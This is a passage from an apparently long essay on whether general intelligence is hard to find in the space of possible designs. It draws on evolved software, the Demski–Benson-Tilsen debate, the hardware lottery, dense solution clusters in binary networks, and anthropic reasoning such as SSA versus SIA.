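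That judgement was about a 2020 model. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models learned from a new kind of task, and their success supports Ngo's view that the task matters a great deal. It also suggests that when one environment stops producing more general skills, people can sometimes build another that produces them, so the difficulty described by the hard paths hypothesis may be a smaller obstacle for engineers than it was for animals.

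### Why programmers do not evolve software

Researchers have also tried to evolve computer programs, and the results seem to count against the view that solutions are common. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, reviewed the field and found that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. By non-trivial he means a program that an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write. A search from scratch can use existing software libraries, but not an earlier version of the program. He found that the best-known successes were optimisations, such as tuning the solution to one particular problem.

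In one of Yampolskiy's examples, a system that its makers presented as an autonomous programmer took 5,700 generations to produce a program that prints "hi", and the program's code still contained random characters and mismatched brackets. A program that prints "I love all humans" took more than six million generations. Yampolskiy also quotes another review, which found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops (one repeated procedure inside another).

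He concludes that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, and that this is why people do not evolve software. A search of a discrete space jumps from one candidate to the next, and he thinks hill climbing fails when the scores also change erratically. But discreteness can't be the whole obstacle, because DNA is also discrete, and so are the 100-bit strings that a hill climber finds quickly when it gets partial credit.

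The difficulty of a search depends on whether a nearly correct candidate scores better than a hopeless one. A program with one wrong character often fails to run, while an organism usually survives a change of one letter in its genome. Even the search for the friendly sentence must have given partly correct candidates some credit, because blindly guessing its 17 letters and spaces would take more than 10^24 tries on average.

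Yampolskiy also blames a shortage of computing power. He quotes an estimate that human evolution took about 10^50 operations, counting DNA copying and protein production as computing. The same estimate put the world's total computing power at about 10^20 operations a second, a rate at which the work would take about 3 × 10^22 years. A more efficient search could get round a shortage of computing power, but extra computing would make much less difference if no path leads to good programs. His observation that longer runs bring diminishing returns fits either explanation.

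The history of artificial neural networks is a reason for caution about inferring from failed attempts that working designs are rare. Research on artificial neurons began in 1943, and until about 2010 people could reasonably ask why artificial networks performed so much worse than natural ones. Artificial networks later succeeded with more data, more computing power and a few new algorithms. An observer in 2000 might have concluded that working networks were rare, when the search methods available at the time were too weak to find them.

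Programmers have since begun to use language models, instead of random mutation, to propose changes to programs. Because these models are trained on an enormous amount of human code, far more of their proposals run and do something sensible. Changing the source of the candidates raises the density of good programs, just as assembling Borges's books from whole words raised the density of sensible ones. Yampolskiy had expected that AGI, once it existed, might help evolve software by judging which programs were promising. Language models arrived sooner and help by writing the candidates. Such a search does not meet his condition of starting from scratch, but that matters little to a company that wants to build AGI and can start from whatever people have already written.

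### Too narrow a sample

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a similar argument about current AI in his debate with Demski. He says that by default, a computer program doesn't contain the algorithmic ideas needed for general intelligence, just as a heap of steel isn't a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of these ideas, so he spreads his probability for AGI over a long period, with some extra weight on the near future.

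In a comment on the debate, he describes AI development as drawing from a very narrow range of architectures, probably none of them generally intelligent, so more draws may not help. By contrast, he says, almost all humans have the core mechanisms of intelligence and differ only in how well those mechanisms work. He adds that a laptop that wrote and ran a random program every five minutes would also produce AGI eventually, but that we can infer basically nothing from this about how close AGI is.

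Benson-Tilsen thinks K may be zero in the region that companies search, as it was in AutoML-Zero's space for any design that needed convolution. But nobody can list what the present architectures leave out, and he relies mostly on a general expectation that complicated, useful things do not appear until somebody has worked out how to make them.

Demski, who expects the missing ideas to be easier to find, objects that the argument about steel would also imply that bridges are a long way off, even though people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen agrees that trying makes a bridge far more likely, but replies that one would still need to know what the first bridge requires, and how much of that remains unsolved, to predict that it will be ready within a few years.

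Demski also doubts that the choice of architecture matters much. He has the impression that, given similar ingenuity and computing power, genetic algorithms do about as well as deep learning, and transformers do about as well as the older recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. If he is right, many different starting points lead to similar results, as we would expect if working designs were common. But he offers no measurements, and the comparison depends heavily on what "similar ingenuity" means. If experts have spent years refining a genetic algorithm, its success is weak evidence about how common working designs are in the space it started from.

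Demski thinks a larger obstacle has been the labour of turning ideas into working systems. A professor's plan for a complete artificial mind might take several generations of students 30 years to build. If AI tools reduced this to a few weeks, people could try all the neglected ideas and combine the good ones. This would help enormously if the literature already contains the necessary ideas. Otherwise, faster programming would mostly produce more failures per year, although Demski thinks quicker feedback would also help people have new ideas.

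Benson-Tilsen considers steady progress in AI weak evidence that the same methods will lead to general intelligence. He imagines someone who sees carriages with one horse, then two, four and eight, and predicts a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. People did build far more powerful vehicles, but only after inventing several other technologies. He thinks the recent rise in AI abilities came mainly from absorbing human writing, and that this cannot continue at the same rate. That writing also leaves out most of the thinking behind it, such as the false starts and half-formed ideas a mathematician drops before writing anything down.

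They also interpret the same experimental result differently. Demski points to research in which language models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write out its code. He takes this as a sign of some creativity, which he expects to increase with larger models and better training. Benson-Tilsen thinks the models only attached a new label to concepts they already had, and that the hard part is forming the concepts. He argues more generally that when a machine does something impressive, we should conclude partly that it is more intelligent than we thought and partly that the task requires less intelligence.

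This second conclusion is reasonable, as chess showed, but someone who always drew it could explain away any success. Demski worries about exactly this, because it is easy to keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot yet do. When he asked for predictions, Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years:

- come up, on their own, with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of human mathematicians
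- do insightful science on their own
- match the language models of 2025 after training on a three-hundredth of the data, a figure he later thought should perhaps have been a thousandth or less

The prediction about data is the easiest to check, because the others depend on judgements about what is interesting or insightful and how much help the model had. Results in mathematics and programming since the debate bear on these predictions in different ways. A model's proof of an open problem supports Demski's expectation that models would pick up some of a good doctoral student's habits of thought. It counts against Benson-Tilsen's prediction only if the model also introduced concepts that mathematicians go on to use. A long programming task done without help supports Demski's claim that AI can speed up research, but it may not require new concepts. Higher benchmark scores would do the least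 to change Benson-Tilsen's mind, since benchmarks mostly consist of short tasks with a clear measure of success.

Even Demski, the optimist in this debate, thinks that larger versions of the 2025 designs would probably not be enough. If the only change until July 2030 were a 568-fold increase in the scale of training runs, he would put the probability of superintelligence at no more than 10 per cent. He started the debate with a probability of about 50 per cent that AI would far surpass humans and rapidly improve itself by 2029, and ended it with about 30 per cent for an explosion in AI abilities before 2030. He thinks that the computing power used for training cannot keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030, and that if nothing extraordinary has happened by then, that will be some evidence against deep learning. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the companies' current line of work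 leads to AGI by 2030 at less than 4 per cent.

### One algorithm or many parts

How rare the missing ideas are depends partly on how many a mind needs. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay from an online forum, contrasts two possibilities. If general intelligence is compact, a single algorithm can deal efficiently with most real-world problems. If it is an ensemble, no general algorithm exists, or any that does is far too slow, and a general intelligence has to combine many narrow algorithms. An improvement in one field would then do little for the others, so the essay predicts much slower progress in an ensemble world.

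A compact design could be harder to find than an ensemble, even though it is probably shorter and short programs come up more often in blind sampling. An ensemble can grow one part at a time. Suppose a mind needs 20 parts, and 1 in 1,000 candidates for each part works. A blind search that has to draw all 20 at once succeeds about once in 10^60 tries. If each part is useful by itself, the search can find them one after another in about 20,000 tries. A single algorithm may be impossible to find in stages like this, because half of it might do nothing useful.

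The essay leans towards the ensemble view on evidence from the human brain. Damage to a particular region can leave adults unable to tell faces apart although they still recognise objects, and in very rare cases the opposite happens. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. The essay treats this narrowing as a strong argument against a fully general algorithm for perception. That seems too quick, because a general learner that mostly saw human faces would also specialise through experience. The essay also allows that evolution may have started with an ensemble and been unable to switch to a compact design, even if one exists.

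A reader suggested dividing the possibilities differently, into minds that apply one process to everything, minds that build specialised processes when they need them, and minds that rely on a fixed set. Humans seem to be mainly the second kind, with some limits, and the essay's author replied that this was mostly what the ensemble view meant. Read that way, the ensemble view is close to Cannell's universal learning hypothesis. It remains unclear how complicated the machinery that builds the specialised processes is, and therefore how hard it is to find.

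The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a mixed account, in which the parts are hard to find but many combinations of them work. He starts from the chemistry of single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Making the extra enzymes uses resources, but it allows many different sets of enzymes to turn the same raw materials into the same products, and random changes can lead to new abilities without wrecking the old ones. Similarly, simple electronic circuits with sixteen logic gates can evolve new functions much more easily than circuits with four, because spare gates allow many different wirings to do the same job.

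Hanson suggests that the brain is general for the same reason. Evolution collected a very large set of carefully made mental tools, along with some simple ways of searching for useful combinations of them. Evolution, individual learning and culture could all do this searching. He thinks early humans may have passed a threshold when they had enough tools to copy one another's behaviour reliably, after which culture could improve much faster than genes. On this account, other primates could have most of the same tools and still fall far short of human achievements.

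Hanson's account fits how some people function surprisingly well after losing half of their brain, since the remaining tools can often do the job in another way. But a general learning algorithm that can use whatever tissue is left would explain this too. Spare parts do not always make solutions denser, as the genetic programming experiment with extra variables showed. Hanson's spare enzymes and gates mainly improve navigability, by giving the search harmless changes that lead around dead ends.

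Hanson expects AI to progress mostly gradually as researchers collect better tools, with occasional jumps when they find an unusually important tool or have enough tools to do a valuable job. If so, early attempts to combine the tools could fail almost every time because too many are still missing, even if thousands of combinations would work with a complete set.

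## The objection that dense regions may have been overlooked

Benson-Tilsen is pessimistic about AI companies because he thinks they draw from a very narrow range of designs. That narrowness can also be a reason for optimism about the designs they haven't tried. A low success rate in the part of a space that has been searched is weak evidence about the rest, so solutions could be plentiful in regions that neither evolution nor engineers have explored.

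Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Cognition spaces*. They place cells, animals, robots and mixtures of living and artificial parts on charts whose axes include computational complexity and the role of development. The known systems cluster in a few places, with large gaps between them. They think the gaps among systems without neurons are mostly forms of cognition that could exist but that neither evolution nor people have produced. Large language models recently filled a gap on another of their charts by making rich conversation with a machine possible. But a large gap need not contain many designs, because the charts show only relative positions and have no scale of distance.

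### Two regions, one of them untried

Suppose a space consists of two regions of equal size, A and B. Searchers have made a million random draws from A and found one solution. They have never drawn from B. The density in A is probably about one in a million, and it is unlikely to be above six in a million, since a density that high would nearly always have produced more than one success. The density of the whole space is the average of the two:

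D = ½ D(A) + ½ D(B).

D could be anywhere from about one in two million, if no design in B works, to slightly more than a half, if every design in B works. The million draws from A do not narrow this range.

Anyone who wants a single estimate therefore has to rely on what they already believed about B. Someone might think there is a 1 per cent chance that one design in a thousand works in B, and that otherwise none does. The expected density of the whole space is then 5.5 in a million, and ten elevenths of that comes from B, which nobody has tried. Someone else, who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, expects 0.55 in a million, a tenfold difference on the same evidence. Another million draws from A would not resolve their disagreement, but 5,000 failures in B would reduce the first person's 1 per cent to less than 1 in 10,000.

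The example treats the two regions as unrelated, but they may be related. If solutions are rare in A because any mind needs a long and exact set of instructions, they are probably rare in B as well. If they are rare because of something peculiar to A, such as the difficulty of keeping an animal alive, A is a poor guide to B. So the objection depends on why evolution and engineers have had so little success where they have searched.

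### What evolution could not try

Evolution changes existing bodies in small steps, and each step has to produce an animal that can survive and breed. In humans, a given letter of the genome changes in roughly one birth in 100 million. If a better brain required five particular changes, and any smaller set of them were fatal, all five would have to occur in the same birth. That would happen about once in 10^40 births, which is Baum's upper estimate for the number of creatures that have ever lived. The obstacle disappears if the intermediate steps are harmless, so it applies only to designs surrounded by worse ones.

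Small steps also preserve old arrangements. In a giraffe, one of the nerves from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. An engineer would reroute it. Later animals may have inherited similar arrangements in the brain from early nervous systems.

Evolved brains also have to be made of cells and run on food. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while a single chip of the kind used to train large AI models can draw 700. An animal whose brain used that much power would have to eat several times as much as a person. Solé and colleagues list energy efficiency, along with historical accident and ecological function, among the factors that have kept evolution to a narrow subset of the workable designs.

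They also contrast the agency of living things and machines, defining agency as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its surroundings so as to sustain itself. They propose to measure it by how much the system's own choices affect its survival. Animals have a great deal of agency in this sense, but artificial systems have little, because people supply their power and can copy, pause or restart them. Evolution would select against a brain that reasoned superbly but couldn't find food, even though a company might find it an excellent product.

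On their chart of systems with brains or artificial counterparts, the artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, so engineers are already working in a region of the design space where evolution could not. The chart doesn't show how many designs in that region would be generally intelligent.

### A comparison with flight

If evolution's limits matter, engineers should sometimes find good designs that evolution could not reach. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for evidence of this by comparing the efficiency of flying animals and machines. It measured both the distance travelled per unit of energy and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, to account for the weight carried.

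The first version of the comparison, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), covered two animals and nine machines. The wandering albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the Boeing 747-400, when the measure of efficiency included mass. The monarch butterfly was at least 3,000 times as efficient as any machine when mass was left out. The page's editor wrote in *flights of wonder* that evolution had "mostly won".

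In 2022 the group added the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S aircraft, which reversed the first result. The Zephyr scored about 112 kilogram-metres per joule, compared with about 2.2 for the albatross. The butterfly still travelled about 200 times as far per joule as the Zephyr, but the scores imply that the butterfly weighs about half a gram and the Zephyr about 75 kilograms.

For an aircraft in level flight that carries all its own energy, the score equals the ratio of lift to drag, times the efficiency of its propulsion, divided by 9.8. Even with perfect propulsion, the Zephyr's score of 112 would require about 1,100 times as much lift as drag, and the best gliders manage about 70. AI Impacts explains that the scores leave out the energy that the Zephyr gets from sunlight and that the animals get from air currents. Most of the Zephyr's lead must come from this uncounted solar energy, so the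 comparison does not show that engineers found a more efficient way to stay in the air.

It does show that engineers found a different region. No animal flies on solar cells, and small changes to an existing bird are unlikely to produce one that does. The reversal also resembles the two-region example, since adding a tenth machine of an unusual kind changed a conclusion based on nine. AI Impacts calls the results weak evidence, because the sample is small and none of the animals or machines was designed purely for these measures. An albatross, for example, also has to lay eggs.

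One case is too few to say how often engineers go beyond evolution's designs. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) describes a plan to compare solutions to about thirty problems, including pumping blood, detecting light and storing energy. The plan included checking how closely the first engineered design to match evolution's performance resembles the evolved one, which would help show whether the two searches end up in the same region. The project's page reports no results.

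### What researchers have not tried

Unlike evolution, engineering does not require half-finished designs to survive, but engineers' sampling of designs is biased too. Hannun thinks that following trends pushes researchers towards exploiting existing models instead of exploring new ones. He compares researchers' judgement of what is worth pursuing to a landscape with many low peaks, where a field can get stuck even though much higher peaks exist. He would spread research money more widely, including on systems in which the mechanisms of evolution, such as the way genes produce a body, can themselves evolve. Such systems build in fewer human assumptions but need more computing power, because most of what they produce is uninteresting.

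The way researchers test ideas adds another bias. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen notes that they can afford large training runs only occasionally, so they use small runs to decide what to put into the large ones. Their feedback is therefore mostly about problems that show up in small runs. A design that works only at large scale would look like a failure in small runs and might never be tried in a large one.

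Whether an idea gets a fair trial also depends on the available equipment. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, whose success she says was delayed largely by unsuitable hardware. Researchers had invented most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to an error. But the processors of the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks require, and the main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach based on logical rules.

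Graphics processors, chips made for video games, changed this. They do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

In terms of the two-region example, people had known for decades where region B was, but hardly anyone had the resources to draw from it. The episode is good evidence that a productive region can be neglected for a long time. It doesn't show how often this happens, because an account of ideas that eventually succeeded leaves out those that were neglected for good reason.

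Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse as chip makers specialise in the operations that current networks use. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design for models that already have customers. She points to capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help image recognition handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators that other networks use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about transformers: hardware built for them could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks might have failed on any machine.

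The designs that evolution and engineers have tried also overlap. Artificial neurons are loosely based on real ones, and the researchers who called for parallel hardware in the 1980s argued partly from how the brain works. If both searches have concentrated on networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections, their results are less independent than they look, and both could have missed a dense region of designs without such networks.

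### People as the designers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection to judging engineers by evolution's record. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that people will design the crucial learning algorithm themselves. Like Hannun, he compares a lifetime of learning to a training run, but he compares the genome to source code that programmers write, leaving evolution out of the comparison. If he is right, the odds that evolution faced don't apply to engineers, because they don't intend to carry out that kind of search.

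He supports this with the record of engineering. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and tested their ideas, rather than breeding thousands of generations of random machines and keeping the ones that stayed up longest. Similarly, people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm he could think of.

He also gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automated search suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier, for example, runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture countless details about the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm has neither property. It may run for weeks on a supercomputer, so each test takes a lot of computation, and it rests on a few general principles, such as that things seen before will probably appear again.

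The record has at least one exception since Byrnes wrote. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* used an automated search to find a new rule for adjusting weights that works on large networks, although the search started from a rule that people had written. Byrnes also concedes that GPT-3 can be seen as a learning algorithm of a kind, since its later layers apply what its earlier layers have picked up from a text. Gradient descent produced that ability without anyone designing it. He doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. If it is, an automated search will have done much of the design work, and the comparison with evolution becomes relevant again.

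His argument also weakens one reason for optimism. If evolution's low success rate doesn't apply to engineers, then the fact that a blind search once succeeded shouldn't reassure them either. Their chances depend on the share of workable algorithms among the ideas people are likely to have, which nobody has measured. Byrnes expects that share to be fairly high because he thinks learning algorithms are simple, and he considers GPT-3 great evidence that an algorithm people can understand can learn common sense. Someone who thinks a mind needs many difficult ideas can accept everything he writes about evolution and still expect general intelligence to take a long time to build.

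### Dense clusters among isolated solutions

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) showed in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* that dense regions can be overlooked in one small mathematical case. They studied a single-layer network with N weights, each either +1 or −1. The network multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

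The task is to memorise αN random examples, where α is the number of examples per weight. Each example is a random string of inputs with a right answer chosen by coin toss. A solution is a setting of the weights that gets every example right. In large networks, solutions exist as long as α is below about 0.833.

A random setting has an even chance of getting each example right, so the average density of solutions for αN examples is 1 in 2^(αN). With 1,001 weights and 400 examples, that is about 1 in 10^120. There are about 10^301 possible settings, so about 10^181 of them are solutions. Earlier work had found that the typical solution is isolated, meaning that a sizeable fraction of the weights must change to reach another one. Standard search methods get stuck on settings that are nearly right. Yet a few simple algorithms solve the problem for values of α up to 0.69–0.75, and their running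 time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

To find out why, Baldassi and colleagues started from solutions that these algorithms had found and changed one weight at a time, keeping a change only if every answer stayed right. They could move very far from the starting solutions this way, because those solutions were in huge connected clusters. Earlier analyses had missed these clusters because they counted all solutions equally, and isolated solutions vastly outnumber the rest.

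Their own analysis gives more weight to solutions with many neighbours. Let n(W, d) be the number of solutions that differ from a solution W in a fraction d of the weights. Each W then counts in proportion to n(W, d)^y. At y = 0 all solutions count equally, and as y rises the crowded ones dominate. The average of

S(d) = (1/N) log n(W, d)

over solutions weighted in this way shows how crowded the surroundings are. If S(d) is above zero at small distances, the number of close neighbours grows exponentially with the size of the network. They found such solutions at every α below 0.833. Very close to them, S(d) is almost as high as it would be if every setting of the weights were a solution.

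When a hidden "teacher" network supplies the right answers in place of coin tosses, the clustered solutions also predict the answers to new examples better than typical solutions do. The team also trained networks with several layers of two-valued weights to read handwritten digits. These networks learned all the training examples, misclassified as few as 1.25 per cent of new ones, and again ended up in large clusters of solutions. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports essentially the same results under conditions closer to a real brain, with more than two possible values for each weight and connections that can't switch between exciting and inhibiting.

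This shows that a simple search can find a solution quickly although solutions are extremely rare and the typical one is isolated. Even an unbiased sample of solutions would miss the dense clusters, because nearly every solution in it would be isolated.

This result is much weaker evidence about intelligence. Most of the analysis is about a network with a fixed architecture memorising random answers, and the algorithms could check every example against the right answer. Someone looking for a new learning algorithm has no such list of right answers. Improvements also seem to be dense around the weights of pretrained language models, but that finding is also about weights, and there is no comparable result for the space of possible minds.

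### Finding the region

An untried region may be empty. Solé and colleagues acknowledge that some gaps on their charts may mark forms that are physically impossible, unreachable by evolution or unstable. The supply of untried regions is also endless, so someone can answer any run of failures by pointing to a new one. The objection is more useful when the people raising it name a region and give a reason to expect solutions there, as the advocates of parallel hardware did in the 1980s.

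A dense region makes the first solution easier to find only if something leads the search there. Suppose a space has a million regions of equal size, and only one contains solutions, which make up a tenth of its designs. The density of the whole space is then one in ten million, so a blind search takes ten million tries on average to find the first solution, just as it would if the solutions were spread evenly. After that, a searcher who stays in the same region needs only about ten tries to find the next one.

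In the network with two-valued weights, something usually leads a search to the dense regions. Baldassi and colleagues built a search that repeatedly estimates how many solutions lie nearby and tends to move towards areas with more of them. It worked for α up to at least 0.65 in almost linear time, while simulated annealing, a standard method, took exponential time. But they suspect that when α is above about 0.77, the dense cores separate from the structure around them and become hard to find. This fits with the best simple algorithms failing at about 0.75, although solutions exist up to 0.833. Using a search like theirs to find minds would require estimating how many working minds lie near a given design, and nobody knows how to do that.

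Benson-Tilsen raises the further difficulty that a searcher has only so many tries. He compares the part of the space that a search can explore to an incompressible fluid, which bulges out in one direction when squeezed in another. Narrowing a search to one region allows more variations there and fewer elsewhere, and widening it does the reverse. The number of tries stays roughly the same, so moving them helps only if the searcher has some idea where the solutions are.

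How a laboratory should divide 1,000 training runs depends on how likely it thinks a new region is to be dense. If one design in 10,000 works in the familiar region, using all the runs there gives a 9.5 per cent chance of success. The laboratory could instead move 300 runs to a new region, where either one design in 100 works or none does. If it puts the chance that one in 100 works at 10 per cent, moving the runs raises its overall chance of success to about 16 per cent. If it puts that chance at 1 per cent, moving them lowers its overall chance to under 8 per cent. The move breaks even at about 3 per cent, and past results from the familiar region can't show whether the chance that the new region is dense is above or below that.

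The number of tries grows as computing gets cheaper, and it would grow further if AI tools made neglected ideas as quick to program as Demski hopes. But in Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's picture of the space of ideas, each new idea adds a dimension, and a researcher who hasn't had the idea starts at or near zero along it. A laboratory can't move 300 runs further along that dimension until somebody has thought of the idea.

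## What a single origin of human intelligence can show

Optimists and pessimists about general intelligence both argue from its single origin in humans. Optimists count planets and stress that evolution succeeded on the only one in their sample, while pessimists count lineages and stress that it succeeded in only one of the many on Earth. The first count is flawed because any observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, and the second because the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from doing so.

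### A sample that contains only successes

A telephone poll can't reveal the opinions of people who have no telephone, which *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) gives as an ordinary example of a selection effect. In an observation selection effect, observers can only see evidence that is compatible with their own existence. Nobody is around to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve on a planet where it never did, so everyone who asks will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. This is true whether evolution produces intelligence on most planets with life or, as in the Hard Intelligence scenario, on 1 in 10^1000.

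The history of the Earth may therefore contain a lot of luck. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* lists candidates including a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets, a freak chemical event that produced the first cells, and a long series of improbable evolutionary steps. Every intelligent species would find coincidences like these in its past, so finding them in ours doesn't tell us whether intelligence is common.

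Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it here, so its presence is good evidence that it is fairly easy. Shulman and Bostrom consider someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The same inference fails for anything our own existence required, including human intelligence. According to *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007), the steps that led to us may have been hugely improbable, and one can argue that a step was likely only if it occurred in another lineage.

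### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading rules with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

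Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if someone had drawn you at random from all the actual observers in your reference class, which is the group you count yourself as belonging to. Here, that group is everyone in the rooms. Before you learn your number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone is in some room either way. A number from 1 to 10 is certain after heads but has only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so

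P(heads | room 1–10) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101,

or about 99 per cent.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails would create a hundred times as many people, so before learning your number you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that your number is low then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, which cancels the first factor and leaves even odds. You can get the same answer by multiplying the probability of each possible world by the number of people in it whose situation you cannot distinguish from your own. Ten people are in the first ten rooms whichever way the coin lands, so the odds stay even.

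Shulman illustrates SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory on heads or 100 on tails. If your phone rings, tails is much more likely. SIA treats existing as the same kind of evidence as getting a call. The comparison is open to dispute because the people in the directory exist whether or not the show calls them, whereas nobody exists before being created.

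### From rooms to planets

Suppose easy and hard evolution seem equally likely before we take our own existence into account. Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't change this, because in both scenarios every member of the class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, easy evolution becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is false.

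SSA leaves the odds unchanged only if, as Neal points out, the theory on which life is rare still makes it likely that at least one observer exists somewhere. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* estimates that the observable universe probably has no more than 10^24 planets. If each had a 1 in 10^1000 chance of producing intelligence, the probability that any of them would is about 1 in 10^976. So if nothing existed beyond the observable universe, our existence would rule out the hard scenario for practical purposes, whichever rule one uses.

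Someone who takes a figure like 1 in 10^1000 seriously must believe in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) say in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* that the currently favoured cosmological theories allow for this. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2022) argues that, under any method of updating that meets a few reasonable conditions, life in our universe is evidence of many universes. By similar reasoning, our existence could be evidence that there were many planets on which intelligence could evolve, rather than evidence that it evolves easily.

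A milder version of hard evolution does not require this. If intelligence evolved on 1 planet in 10^20, a universe with 10^24 planets would contain about 10,000 civilisations. SSA would then give us no reason to doubt the rate of 1 in 10^20, even though evolution would typically fail on an enormous number of planets before succeeding on one.

### Late arrival, an empty sky and simulated people

SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers are in a situation they can't tell apart from ours, and that number can fall if intelligence evolves more easily. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be many civilisations, but few would have arrived as late as we did. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest that SIA might favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve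 and appears on many, but not all, planets with life.

We also see no sign of anyone else. If civilisations were common and tended to spread, one of them would probably have settled the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. Neal has a simple model of this trade-off. Let p be the chance that someone with exactly your memories arises if no other species interferes. The same unknown facts about planets, life and brains that make p larger also make other civilisations more common. Let V measure how many opportunities other species have had to arise and reach us, and f how likely they are to use them. The expected number of species that interfere is then fpV, and the chance that someone with your memories exists is

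p × e^(−fpV).

For given values of f and V, your existence is most likely when fpV = 1. It would be about 800 times less likely if evolving intelligence were ten times easier than that, because another civilization would almost certainly have got here first, and about 37 times less likely if it were a hundred times harder. The absence of visible alien civilizations therefore limits how easy evolving intelligence can be, but it doesn't support probabilities as low as 1 in 10^1000.

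Neal's model also shows why evidence that intelligence is common may reveal little about brains. The chance p is a product of many factors, such as how often planets form and how often life begins on them, and any of them could be higher than expected. One factor in his example is the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, which he supposes we already know to within a factor of about six. If the evidence raises the estimate of p tenfold, the estimate of this chance rises by only about 6 per cent, because most of the uncertainty lies in the other factors. The estimate of a factor that accounted for half of the uncertainty (measured as the variance of the logarithm) would rise about threefold. How much we can learn from SIA about the difficulty of finding a brain design therefore depends on how uncertain that difficulty was compared with the other factors.

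Another explanation for the empty sky is a barrier ahead of us. Perhaps travel between stars is impractical, or civilisations destroy themselves before they attempt it. Intelligence could then be common even though the sky looks empty. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who initially gave such explanations only a 0.1 per cent chance would, under SIA, come to strongly prefer them to the view that intelligence is rare. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* argues that SSA and Neal's method also imply that the barriers ahead are larger than we would otherwise think.

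The two rules can still lead to different conclusions about whether we are alone in the universe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* studies civilisations that expand across space and change it visibly. Under SIA, it is very likely that such civilisations exist but that their light won't reach us for roughly a billion years or more. Under SSA, with a reference class of observers in intelligent civilisations, we are more likely to be alone than under SIA.

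The simulation argument complicates matters further. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might run so many that simulated people with our experiences far outnumber people who evolved. Under SIA, even a small initial probability of this makes it nearly certain that we are simulated. The number of simulated people then depends on how much of the universe's matter and energy civilisations turn into computers. If one civilisation can take over a galaxy, a thousand civilisations there would not produce many more simulations than one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, provided it is common enough for civilisations to claim most of the available resources. Combining SIA with the simulation argument also supports the feasibility of AI more directly, because advanced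 AI would make it easier to create large simulated populations.

These conclusions depend on counting observers under hypotheses that nobody can describe in much detail. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), which uses SIA to adjust its estimates of how often civilisations arise, says it is "probably hopeless to find a good model" for the number of observers.

### Objections to SIA

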